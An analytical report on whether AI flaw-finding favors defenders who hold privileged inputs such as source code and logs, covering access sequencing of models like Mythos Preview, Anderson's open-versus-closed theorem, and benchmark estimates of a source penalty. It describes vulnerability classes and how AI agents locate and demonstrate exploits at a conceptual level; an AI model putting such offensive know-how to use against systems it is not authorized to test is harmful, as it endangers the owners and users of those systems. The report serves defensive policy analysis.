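# AI capabilities that favor defenders because they require privileged data or system access

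## Attackers, defenders and the order in which they get AI

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let a stranger read or change data. Computer security depends largely on whether the program's owner or an intruder finds these flaws first. Over 2025 and 2026, AI models became good at finding such flaws, and the companies that build these models had to decide who should get them and in what order. The answer depends partly on what data or access a model needs. A *privileged input* is data or system access that a target's owner has and an outside attacker normally lacks, such as a program's code, a network's logs or a hospital's patient records. Where a use of AI needs such an input, owners may have an advantage even without a release policy that favors them.

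### One model, two users

Suppose two people ask the same AI model to look for flaws in a hospital website where patients read test results and book appointments. One works on the hospital's security team and gives the model the site's code and logs. The other is a stranger who sees only the login page.

When the employee uses the model, it starts from the *source code*, the program as people write it. It can read the function that fetches a test result and see that it takes a record number from the web address and returns the record without checking whose it is. Any patient could read another patient's results by changing the number. The model can then look for every other page that uses the same function. It can also work out from the logs whether somebody has already used the flaw, because a visitor who requests records 5001, 5002, 5003 and so on is easy to spot.

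The same model has much less to work with when the stranger uses it. It can type odd strings into the username box, compare the error messages, time the responses, guess which software the portal runs and look up published flaws in that software. It cannot reach the test-results page without an account. But if the stranger is a patient, they can find the missing check in about a minute by changing the number and seeing what comes back. For this flaw, access to the code lets the employee search faster and more completely, but a patient can find the flaw without it.

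The missing check is a *vulnerability*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes as a flaw in a program's design or implementation that someone can use to compromise its security or functionality. An *exploit* is a working method of using the flaw, here a short script that counts through the record numbers. A *patch* is a change to the code that removes the flaw. CSET warns against "patching the exploit", which the hospital would be doing if it blocked visitors who request records in sequence instead of adding the missing check. The script would stop working, but anyone could still get the records by requesting them in random order.

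Testers call the employee's method *white-box testing* and the stranger's *black-box testing*. *White Box Testing*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the first as a method that assumes "explicit and substantial knowledge" of the target's internal structure. NIST's entry *black box testing* defines the second as a method that assumes no such knowledge.

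Many real cases fall in between. The portal probably has a phone app, and every patient who installs it receives a copy of the program as a *binary*, the machine-readable form in which vendors ship software. *Reverse engineering* means working out from the binary how the program functions, and the stranger can do it at home without the hospital noticing. If the hospital bought the portal, the vendor may have kept the source code, leaving the hospital's security team with only binaries too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which the AI company announced early access to a powerful model for selected defenders, lists "black box testing of binaries" among the tasks the company expected them to do.

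The logs are a more dependable advantage. They are part of the hospital's *telemetry*, the records that computers and networks produce about what happens on them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organizations that are slow to update their defenses, describes how AI can use system logs and network traffic to list an organization's devices, software components and dependencies, and to keep the list current as configurations change. Such a list might show the hospital that a forgotten test copy of the portal is still online. The stranger would have to find that copy by probing, and the probes would show up in the telemetry.

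Something close to the employee's half of the example happened in early 2026. AISLE (2026), a security company, announced that its AI analyzer had found 38 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, a medical-records program that more than 100,000 medical providers use. SecurityWeek reported that two were critical "SQL injection" flaws, which let a user insert commands into the database through an input. Anyone with a login could have used them to steal data and credentials. Another flaw let an attacker bypass an authorization check, much as in the imaginary portal. Some of the framing is promotional. AISLE calls all 38 flaws critical, though only two have that severity rating, and it compares its results with a human audit that disclosed 23 flaws in 2018, although the two searches were eight years apart.

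AISLE explains in its account of the findings that the analyzer worked on OpenEMR's codebase. OpenEMR is open source, so anyone can read that code, and an attacker with a similar tool could have run the same search at the same time. The case is therefore decent evidence that AI can find serious flaws in health software when it has the source code, but not that defenders have an advantage.

### Why developers care who goes first

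A model that can find a missing security check for a hospital can also find it for a thief. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of automated penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to learn where it is weak. The results can help defenders fix the weaknesses or help attackers exploit them.

Letting a model find flaws but forbidding it to write exploits is a poor way to separate defensive from offensive use. CSET points out that defenders need exploits too, because running one against a repaired program helps check the repair. A successful attack proves that the program is still unsafe, though a failed one doesn't prove that it is safe. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the restrictions developers place on general-purpose models can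 also block legitimate security work. A request for a working exploit may read the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker, and the model often cannot verify who is asking or whether they have permission.

*Access sequencing* means giving an AI model or capability to some users, usually defenders, before others. If a hospital gets a model some months before an attacker does, it can find and repair a missing security check before the attacker starts looking for one. Developers sequenced access repeatedly in 2026. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organizations in April under Project Glasswing, and in November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber first to a small group of approved customers through its vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the aim as reaching trusted defenders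 "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale". Sequencing is one form of *differential access*, the broader policy of shaping who can use an AI capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers.

This kind of head start is temporary. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards against misuse. The hardest case is the *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer can't control who uses it or see how they use it. *Asymmetry by Design* concedes that restrictions cannot fully stop adversaries, who can use open models just behind the frontier, steal an advanced model or build their own. Holding a model back also leaves most defenders without it in the meantime.

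### The claim, and what it runs together

An advantage that didn't depend on a head start would therefore be valuable to defenders. This report examines the claim that some AI capabilities provide one because they work only with an input that defenders hold. If so, giving the model to everyone at once would help defenders and give attackers little. This would be a *structural advantage*, meaning one that comes from who holds a needed input rather than who received the model first, so it would remain when the model became public.

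The security vendor Aikido responded to the alarm about Mythos by arguing that defenders already know their own code, dependencies and running systems, while attackers see little of them, according to daily.dev's summary of its post. Aikido cited 1,000 AI penetration tests, in which those with full source code found seven times as many critical issues as "grey-box" tests, where the tester has partial knowledge. This figure comes second-hand from a vendor, and the comparison doesn't cover attackers with no inside knowledge.

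Some tasks require privileged access more strictly than others. A model needs the logs to search them for suspicious logins, but it can search for flaws in a portal without having the code, though more slowly and with more gaps. The claim that privileged access favors defenders therefore looks strong for the first kind of task and a matter of degree for the second. It also holds only if attackers can't use *substitution*, which is getting the result that a privileged input would give by inferring it from outside, stealing it, or finding it in public data.

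Even when a capability cannot work without privileged data or system access, the claim that it favors defenders conflates three questions with different answers: who has the model, who has the data or access, and who can act on the result.

Even when a model is released to everyone, many defenders lack the money and expertise to use it, according to *Asymmetry by Design*, which includes hospitals among the frequent targets with few resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI tools are hard to adopt in critical sectors, where reliability is essential, because there is no standard way to assure their quality. Attackers don't face this constraint, since a thief whose tool is wrong nine times in ten can try again, while a hospital tool that breaks the patient portal stops patients from seeing their results.

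"The defender" is often several parties. In the example, the vendor may hold the source code, the hospital holds the logs, and every patient with a phone holds the app's binary. Each may have to ask the others for material the model needs. With open-source software, the source code is not privileged. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber on the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Shao reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model produced working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown. Anybody with that model could have searched the same code, so in such cases the order in which people get the model matters about as much as it can. OpenAI tries to tie use of the model to legitimate control of the target by limiting Trusted Access to work on systems and data that the user owns, operates or has explicit authorization to test. But an outsider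 with an open-weight model has not agreed to those terms.

Who can fix the flaw depends on who wrote the software. If the hospital wrote its own portal, the employee can add the missing check that afternoon. If it bought the portal, the employee can report the flaw, wait for the vendor's patch, test it and find a time to install it. In the talk *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, the computer scientist Dawn Song cited in passing an estimate that hospitals take 471 days on average to deploy a remedy. She also noted that an attacker needs only one attack that works while defenders have to fix every flaw, and concluded that frontier AI may help attackers more in the near term. The gap between a fix and its use also limits what researchers can measure. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of the firms that received Mythos Preview early, cautions that a vendor's fix does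 not show whether or when users installed it. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws its model could find.

Defenders can change their own systems in ways no outsider can. The hospital can take the results page offline tonight or replace the portal. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* treats this control over which systems to run and which code to deploy as a central advantage for defenders, and expects it to grow as AI reviews more code before release. In August 2025 the paper rated the current advantage as small because most code in use was already written and AI models struggled more with reworking old code than with writing new code. The second reason has probably weakened, since by June 2026 Anthropic listed rebuilding old codebases in safer programming languages among the defensive uses of models like Mythos Preview. The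 first still applies, and a hospital that runs a ten-year-old portal still has to replace it. Similarly, an earlier CSET analysis found that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if it performs their overloaded tasks reliably and if they can keep up with the faster discovery of vulnerabilities, but considered that outcome "far from guaranteed".

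## When needing privileged data favors the defender

People in computer security often say that defenders play on their "home field". *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (Tang, Saade and Kelly, 2024), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, explains this as the idea that a system's owners should know how it fits together, what data it holds and what its normal traffic looks like. The report predicted that AI would favor defenders in the near term, particularly those who used this knowledge. Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) called AI the best opportunity to give defenders "a decisive advantage over attackers". Google sells security services, and its charitable arm funds the institute's work on AI and security, so these aren't two independent opinions.

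Security companies made the same argument about the stronger models of 2026. Aikido argues that attackers have less context, so they need more attempts and must pay for more computation to find each flaw. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, adds that owners can show their whole codebase to the best commercial model, while attackers who must keep their work secret are limited to weaker models on their own machines. If open-weight models caught up, PentesterLab's argument would weaken because it depends on defenders having the better model, but Aikido's would still hold.

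Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, is more cautious. He collects nine arguments for a defensive advantage and nine for an offensive one, but does not judge which side they favor overall. Three of the defensive arguments concern privileged inputs. Defenders control their network's layout, can observe almost anything that happens on it, and can give their AI as much local computing power as they can afford. For example, a hospital can scan a gigabyte of its own software on a powerful machine on site. An intruder scanning the same files must either run a model on the hospital's computers or send the files out, and both may set off an alarm.

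Defenders don't always use the privileged data and access they have. Tang and colleagues write that the home-field advantage is "often not realized" because many security teams are overwhelmed by data and alerts. AI might well help with that, but it would be helping defenders use an advantage they already had in principle.

### Four conditions

"Home field" is too loose a phrase to show whether a particular AI capability favors defenders. This report therefore splits the question into four conditions:

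1. The privileged input greatly improves the result.
2. Attackers lack the input.
3. Attackers cannot substitute for it.
4. The skill is of little use to attackers on the inputs they do hold.

If all four hold, defenders have a structural advantage. Each condition can fail separately.

Keeping an input private protects very little if the input barely improves an AI system's results. Some inputs, such as a system's configuration, can improve them a lot. For example, a hospital may run a version of a program with a known flaw but have the flawed feature switched off. An AI system that can read the hospital's configuration can tell the staff that they don't need to do anything, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes, whereas an attacker finds out only by trying to exploit the flaw. Access to source code may help less over time. *AEGIS* (2026), which presents a system that plans attacks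 for defense exercises, expects the advantage of this white-box access to narrow as AI improves. The concern is reasonable, though it is a passing remark about future work rather than a measurement.

If attackers have the same data and access as defenders, the outcome depends on skill and effort. OpenEMR was one example, since anyone can read its code, and hacking competitions are another. In an attack/defense contest, each team has to keep its own servers running while it breaks into the others'. The teams normally run the same software, so each can find its rivals' flaws by studying its own copy. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) entered AI agents in such contests and found no statistically significant difference between how often they broke in and how often they defended successfully while keeping their services up. A test like this can miss a real difference, but one would expect rough parity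 when neither side has privileged data or access.

If attackers can find a substitute for privileged data, the data protects its owner only until they do. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who once led the hacking team of the US National Security Agency, on how his team came to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it. The team learned by patient observation which technologies were actually in use, whereas the owners knew which ones they had intended to use. Few attackers have had the patience for this, but AI may greatly reduce the effort it takes.

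The last condition is the one I would expect readers to overlook.

Suppose the hospital's portal code is secret and nobody outside can infer it. A model that can find a missing check in that code can also find one in the open-source web server that the portal runs on, which anyone can download. Lohn notes that attackers can search open-source software without sending anything to or from the victim's machines. AI would then help the hospital find flaws in its own code and help attackers find them in shared code, and an attacker would target whichever was weaker. Reading logs comes closer to meeting this condition, because an outsider has few logs worth reading, but the skill still transfers somewhat. Tang and colleagues point out that a ransomware gang can use the AI tools that search a company's internal records to translate and sort stolen files.

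### Anderson's theorem

The conditions don't measure how large an advantage is. People have long disputed whether publishing a program's source code helps its defenders or its attackers more. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, showed that under standard assumptions about how testing improves software, publishing the code favors neither side in the long run. He proposed this answer in 2002 in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* and developed it in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

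Each flaw i has a rate E_i, roughly the chance that one random test triggers it, and survives t tests with probability e^(-E_i t). If an hour of testing has a 1% chance of triggering a flaw, the flaw has a 37% chance of surviving 100 hours and almost no chance of surviving 1,000.

A large program has many flaws, which tests trigger at very different rates. Testers find the easy ones first, so progress slows down. Anderson shows that after a long time t of testing, the failure rate, meaning the chance that the next test triggers any remaining flaw, is about K/t, where K is a constant that reflects how good the code was to begin with. This is because in a well-tested program, the number of flaws with a rate near ε is proportional to 1/ε, so about as many flaws take 1,000 to 10,000 hours to find as take 10,000 to 100,000. Adding up the flaws' rates, each weighted by the flaw's chance of surviving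 the testing so far, gives K/t. With K = 10, a program that has had 10,000 hours of testing fails about once per 1,000 hours, and another 10,000 hours only halves that rate.

Now suppose the vendor hides the source code, so that finding each flaw takes λ times as much effort (λ is the *source penalty*). If earlier testers had the code and only the next one lacks it, the failure rate drops to K/(λt). But if nobody ever had the code, the earlier testing was less effective too. With λ = 5, the 10,000 hours of testing removed only as many flaws as 2,000 hours with the code would have. The program would therefore fail once per 200 hours of testing with the code. Without the code, the next tester takes five times as long, so the program fails once per 1,000 hours, the same rate as before, because the two factors of λ cancel.

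Anderson cites a 1999 paper by the software researchers Fenton and Neil for the suggestion that λ lies between 3 and 5 in mature systems. The paper is too old to be direct evidence about AI models, for which later sections give newer evidence.

Anderson also looked for real data that fit the model. Eric Rescorla's study of public bug databases had found that vulnerabilities ran out very slowly, as K/t would predict. But Anderson acknowledges that the same data may be consistent with no decline at all, so they support the model only weakly.

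The theorem assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that testers find them at random, and that someone fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson didn't think these assumptions held in practice. He compared his result to the theorem in economics that different kinds of auction should raise the same revenue. Real auctions raise very different amounts, and economists use the theorem to work out which departures from the ideal to look for.

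### Where the symmetry breaks

Delays are one departure, because K/t describes the long run and attackers and defenders often race over something new. If a researcher publishes a new type of attack, anyone can look through the Linux source code to see whether it applies. To try it on Windows, an outsider must first build test cases and tools. Microsoft can read its own code in the meantime, so the privileged input gives it a head start. A defender may not use that time, however. Anderson mentions a finding that IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time somebody reported them.

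Flaws can also be correlated, so that finding one leads to others. This can help defenders, who can train programmers and build tools against a whole class of mistakes at once. But it also means that protection based on secrecy can fail quickly. Banks protected cash-machine PINs with specialized processors whose design was fairly obscure, and for about 20 years few people outside the payment industry looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the technology became largely ineffective. The banks hadn't used their privileged knowledge to find the flaws themselves.

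Access to source code can help a defender find more flaws, but the defender gains nothing from this unless it fixes them, and the incentives to do so can be weak. Anderson reports that his team once gave a vendor nine months before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all of it arguing internally about which department was to blame. Some vendors kept quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to release a patch, and the US government preferred to hear about vulnerabilities in some products first so that its agencies could exploit them for a while.

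Software keeps growing, and its newest parts have had the least testing, so experienced testers look there first. Anderson thinks one real benefit of source code to an attacker is that it shows which parts are new. A vendor that keeps its code private therefore gains a small advantage on top of λ. But frequent updates also mean that much of its product never gets the long testing that the model assumes.

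### Can AI make insider testing count for more?

In Anderson's model, testers with privileged access don't matter much. Vendors first test a product with employees who can read the code, then release it to outside testers who can't. Each hour of employee testing is worth λ hours of outside testing. Anderson argues that the outsiders' work soon outweighs the employees', even if λ is as high as 100, because there are so many more outsiders. Suppose 40 employees test a program for six months, about 40,000 hours in all, and then 20,000 outsiders try it. At λ = 5, the outsiders match the employees' work after ten hours each. At λ = 100, they need 200 hours each, which is still only a few months of regular use.

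This argument depends on the price of labor. The vendor paid its employees salaries, and each new flaw cost more to find than the last, so the vendor eventually stopped paying for the search, while the outsiders worked for free. AI changes this because a model costs about the same to run for insiders and outsiders. For the same money, an insider then gets λ times as much effective testing as an outsider and doesn't have to stop when staff time runs out. Cheap AI testing could therefore plausibly reverse Anderson's conclusion if vendors spend a reasonable amount on it.

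Defenders may not need the most advanced models to start. A security specialist interviewed for Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) said a company without access to Mythos Preview could run a generally available model on its own code and still find "a ton of vulnerabilities".

Mosk provides the best evidence on what happens when insiders test with a strong model. Before the firms in Project Glasswing received Mythos Preview, their own teams had found only about 13% of the publicly disclosed flaws in their products. This fits Anderson's account, although it is unknown who found another quarter of the flaws. With the model, the average firm's internal finds rose from about 4 a month to 32. But outside reports roughly tripled over the same period, and internal finds account for only about a third of the total increase.

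Some outsiders did respond as if insiders had already found the flaws. Researchers who had previously worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Mosk also finds that, relative to flaws in Chinese firms' products, flaws in the Glasswing firms' products became about 70% less likely to be under attack already when they were disclosed. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell mainly because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using. It is unclear how many of these would have become dangerous later.

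The study also can't isolate the value of privileged access, because the Glasswing firms had both their own source code and a better model than outside researchers could get. Their gains therefore reflect a structural advantage from the code and a temporary one from earlier access to the model.

More insider testing may not be enough. Anderson notes that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, and then a second person can quickly find several flaws. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) argues similarly that a defender's AI model has a limited budget and explores only part of what a program can do, so an attacker with a stronger model, or a good idea about where to look, can succeed somewhere else. Code that passes today's tests may also have flaws that later models can find.

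How much this matters depends on whether attackers search for flaws differently from defenders. NCC Group's *The Symmetry Problem* argues that AI tools on both sides are good at finding the same well-documented types of flaw, such as SQL injection, because their training data contains many examples. If so, a defender who runs an ordinary model first will remove many of the flaws that an attacker's ordinary model would find, but this would hardly affect a skilled attacker who looks for unusual ones.

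### When only the defender has the code

Anderson's theorem compares a program that everyone can read with one that nobody can. The hospital's staff can read the portal's code but strangers can't, so the calculation below extends his model to this case. The calculation is this report's own illustration, and its inputs are invented.

Suppose the defender tests for D hours with the source code and fixes every flaw found. The failure rate is then K/D. An attacker who spends A hours without the code does the equivalent of A/λ hours with it. Adding up the failure rate K/t from t = D to t = D + A/λ gives the number of new flaws the attacker can expect to find:

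K ln(1 + A/(λD))

Let K = 10, D = 10,000 and A = 2,000. The attacker expects to find 1.8 flaws if hiding the code makes no difference (λ = 1), 1.5 with a small penalty of λ = 1.25, and 0.4 at λ = 5, the top of the range that Anderson cites. One flaw may be all an attacker needs, and the chance of finding at least one falls from 84% at λ = 1 to 77% at λ = 1.25 and 32% at λ = 5. So a large source penalty protects the hospital quite well, but a small one barely helps.

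Now suppose AI lets both sides do 100 times as much testing. D becomes 1,000,000 and A becomes 200,000, but A/(λD) is the same as before, and so is the result. The attacker still expects 1.8, 1.5 or 0.4 flaws. Equal progress in AI neither wears down the defender's advantage nor adds to it, as long as λ itself stays put. (If one side gets the speedup earlier, the ratio does change.)

This result depends heavily on the mix of flaws. It holds because the defender's testing removes the easiest flaws, which the attacker would also have found first. It fails in Anderson's extreme example of a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker with the code will find some flaw after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, but has only about a 0.1% chance of having found that particular one. Anderson concludes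 that large numbers of rare flaws favor attack over defense.

Putting his million rare flaws into the same illustration gives very different results when both sides speed up:

| Source penalty (λ) | Mixed flaws, original effort | Mixed flaws, both sides × 100 | Equally rare flaws, original effort | Equally rare flaws, both sides × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 200 |
| 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 160 |
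| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |

With the original effort, the two kinds of program look almost the same. After the speedup, an attacker searching the program with equally rare flaws finds 40 of them even at λ = 5, because the defender has still removed only one flaw in a thousand. Real programs probably lie between these two kinds. The defender's access to the code still cuts the number of flaws the attacker finds by a factor of five, but this helps little when the attacker needs only one.

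The illustration also assumes instant repairs and a fixed number of attackers. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. In its model, defenders take time to discover each flaw and then queue it for patching, while attackers who have found a flaw attract more attackers to it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the group of attackers grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they clear the queue.

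In their numerical example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and the effective patching rate is 0.20. Attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. When AI doubles the abilities of both sides, discovery rises to 0.50 and effective patching to 1.20, but attacker growth rises to 0.55, which exceeds the discovery rate. The average number of exploits per flaw then has no upper limit, because a few flaws stay undiscovered for so long and attract so many attackers in the meantime.

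The rates are examples, not measurements, and the result depends on what the model holds fixed. Cosandal and colleagues double how fast attackers gather but not how fast each one finishes and leaves, which is why attacker growth more than triples. They also keep the arrival rate of new flaws constant. If every rate in the model doubled, the average would still be 34, because everything would simply happen twice as fast. Equal progress in AI therefore preserves the defender's position only if it speeds up everything about equally, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

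## What source code lets a defender do with AI

The range Anderson cites for the source penalty λ predates today's AI models. These models use code differently from human testers, mainly because it is practical for them to read nearly all of it.

### How an AI agent reviews code

An *AI agent* is a model that can use tools, such as a command line, and choose its next step from the results. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic set up such agents to search for flaws. Each agent worked in a sealed environment with a program and its source code. The prompt amounted to a paragraph asking the agent to find a vulnerability.

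A model rates each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that checks logins or reads data from the internet gets a 5. Separate agents then search different files, starting with the highest rated, so that they don't all find the same flaw. Someone without the hospital portal's code can guess that the login page matters, but can't guess that there is an old file for importing lab results.

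Next, the agent reads its file and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived. The code checked that the end of a reported range was valid but didn't check the start. This was usually harmless, but if the start was about two billion positions away from any sensible value, the arithmetic overflowed. The code then deleted the only entry in a list and tried to attach a new entry to it, which crashed the machine. A tester who hadn't read the code would have had little reason to try such a start value.

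The agent then runs the program to test its hypothesis. Owners can make this step much more reliable because they can rebuild the program with extra checks. Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer, a tool that developers compile into a program to catch illegal uses of memory. They reported 112 flaws found by an earlier Claude model to the makers of Firefox, and all of them were real. The agent can also learn from the owner's existing tests how to start each part of the program and what the correct output looks like.

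An agent that has the source code still benefits a lot from running the program. XBOW (2026), which sells automated penetration testing, compared how well Mythos Preview read source code with how well it worked on live systems. According to SecurityWeek, the model excelled with both the code and the running program but did less well with the code alone.

Some flaws don't cause a crash. The portal's missing check is one, because the program runs as written when it returns another patient's medical record. To recognize the mistake, an agent must know that patients should see only their own records. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can often infer the intended behavior from the code, but the researchers can't confirm these findings as reliably as memory errors. A design document that lists who may see which records would help here.

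Finally, a second agent receives the report and checks whether the flaw is real and important enough to pass on.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites and applications, built a more elaborate version of this process. *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (Bourzikas, 2026) describes how the company ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own *repositories*, where developers store a project's code. Cloudflare had first tried running an ordinary coding agent on a repository. In 100,000 lines of code, a single session usefully covered perhaps 0.1% of what an attacker might target before the model's working memory filled up.

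In Cloudflare's new process, one group of agents reads the repository and writes an architecture document that covers the build commands, the points where outside data enters, and the boundaries between more and less trusted parts. About fifty agents then search the code at the same time, each looking for one type of attack in a small area. They can compile and run test code. Another agent tries to disprove each finding. It has a different prompt and cannot report flaws of its own, so it only reviews what the others found.

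Cloudflare considers the tracing stage the most important. After the agents confirm a flaw in a shared library (code that many programs reuse), other agents search an index of all the company's repositories to find out whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw from outside. An outsider may be able to read the library but can't read the private programs that call it, so the owner has privileged data even when the flaw is in public code.

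### What the reviews found

Anthropic ran its agents on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. The runs produced the crash described above and several dozen other findings. The run that found the crash cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, as well as a 16-year-old one that the researchers thought would be hard to exploit.

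Anthropic also checked the model's severity ratings for flaws. Human reviewers examined 198 of the model's reports, agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. This is good evidence that the ratings are useful for deciding what to look at first. But Anthropic hired the reviewers and normally sent them the flaws already rated most severe, so the figures may not hold for the thousands of findings that nobody had reviewed.

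*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes much less dramatic results for curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Somebody with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for Stenberg, its lead developer. The scan's report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, which it rated as low severity. Three of the others were behaviors that curl's documentation already covered, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, with few false alarms among them.

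Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mostly marketing. This is fair for curl, but curl was an unusually hard target because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. The easy flaws were gone, as Anderson's model would predict.

The scan hadn't found everything either. In *curl up 2026 summary*, written after a meeting in late May, Stenberg reports that the team already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, which was also due to fix the one from Mythos Preview. Outside researchers, many of them using AI, were sending more than one security report a day. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he describes a later AI scan that produced 45 reports. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered 36 just bugs.

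Cloudflare doesn't say how many flaws it found, so its test is more informative about method than about results. It reports that other advanced models found "a fair number" of the same flaws. Mythos Preview stood out mainly for combining several minor flaws into one attack and proving that it worked. Cloudflare also had more false alarms in code written in C and C++, where programmers manage memory themselves, than in code written in safer languages.

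None of these tests measures how much the source code helped, because the agents always had it. To measure that, researchers need to run the same agent on the same target twice, once with the code and once without it.

### The same target with and without the code

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 small programs, each built with one main flaw. Ten were web services written in Python and ten were network services written in C. In every run, an agent could send requests to the running program, and in half of the runs it could also read the source code. With three models and five ways of organizing the agents, there were 600 runs in all. A run counted as a success only when an automatic checker confirmed that the agent had identified the right type of flaw and demonstrated it.

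Agents succeeded in 67% of runs with the code and 33% without it. These rates allow a rough estimate of λ. One attempt with the code leaves a 33% chance of missing the flaw. An attempt without it leaves a 67% chance, so an outsider needs about 2.8 attempts to bring the chance of missing it down to 33%. In general, if p is the success rate with the code and q is the rate without it:

λ = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

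The table applies this report's formula to the two kinds of program, using success rates averaged from David and Gervais's results for each target.

| Targets | Success with code | Success without code | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 programs | 67% | 33% | 2.8 |
| 10 web services | 88% | 61% | 2.3 |
| 10 network services in C | 46% | 5% | 13 |

In the earlier illustration, the attacker had an 84% chance of finding at least one flaw if the code was public. That chance falls to 57% with λ = 2.3 and to 14% with λ = 13. If OpenBSD were closed and each run still cost the same, Anthropic's $20,000 search would cost an outsider about $56,000 at λ = 2.8 and $260,000 at λ = 13. A criminal group that expects a large ransom would still pay $56,000 but might not pay $260,000.

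Source code helped much more with some flaws than with others, which the averages don't show. One of the web services, like the hospital portal, didn't check whose record a user was requesting. Agents found this flaw in 73% of runs with the code and 67% without it, so hiding the code barely helped. They found the SQL injection flaw in every run, with or without the code. But they found a flaw in how a program verified login tokens in every run with the code and only 40% of runs without it. In one of the C programs, the developer had written a privileged password into the code. Agents found this flaw in 73% of runs with the code and never without it, because the password was easy to see in the code but very hard to guess.

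The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which they aren't. A single agent without the code succeeded in 33% of runs. Under the formula, three agents working separately on the same target should succeed about 70% of the time, but David and Gervais found that they succeeded only 53% of the time. Some flaws are hard for every agent, so repeated attempts help less than the formula implies. For those flaws, an outsider may need far more than 2.8 attempts, or may never succeed.

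Defenders may benefit from the code more than these success rates suggest, because they can often repair a flaw without demonstrating an attack. In another 49 runs with the code, all on the C programs, agents named the right type of flaw but couldn't prove it. Counting these runs as successes for the defender raises the rate with the code to 83%, compared with the 33% of runs in which an outsider had a working demonstration. Some of the unproven suspicions would be harder to act on, however, because the defender would have to separate them from false alarms.

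The experiment's main weakness is that its programs are only 15 to 44 lines long. An agent can read such a program in seconds, and an outsider has very few places to probe. In real software both sides have to search much more, and it's unclear whose task grows faster. David and Gervais also tried two programs of more than 10,000 lines, but they consider two targets too few to generalize from. The models in the main test, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2, are also older than Mythos Preview. These limitations make the estimates of λ rough, though they are the best available for AI agents.

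#### Why other benchmarks don't settle it

The XBOW benchmark, a larger test set, seems to offer a second estimate. It consists of 104 small web applications, each hiding a piece of text that an agent can retrieve only by breaking in. Shannon's *benchmark results*, published by its developers, report that Shannon Lite, an open-source AI penetration tester, solved 96% of the tasks with the source code, compared with about 85% for leading agents and human experts who worked without it. The formula would give λ = 1.7 for these figures.

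However, the two figures come from different agents, and Shannon's developers had removed hints from their version of the tasks. They concede in *Achieving 96.15% Success on a Hint-Free, Source-Aware XBOW Benchmark* that the comparison is "not apples-to-apples". An agent's score can also depend heavily on the model inside it. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, on the same benchmark without the source code. Its average success rate was 67% with GPT-5, 80% with GPT-5.2 and 92% with GPT-5.5.

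Shannon's result therefore implies a λ of 2.9 when compared with GPT-5's, but only 1.3 when compared with GPT-5.5's. The choice of comparison model changes the estimate more than any contribution the source code might make. GPT-5.5 also had a higher spending limit, but it still solved 89 of the 104 tasks when Dhakal and colleagues counted only successes that cost 75 cents or less.

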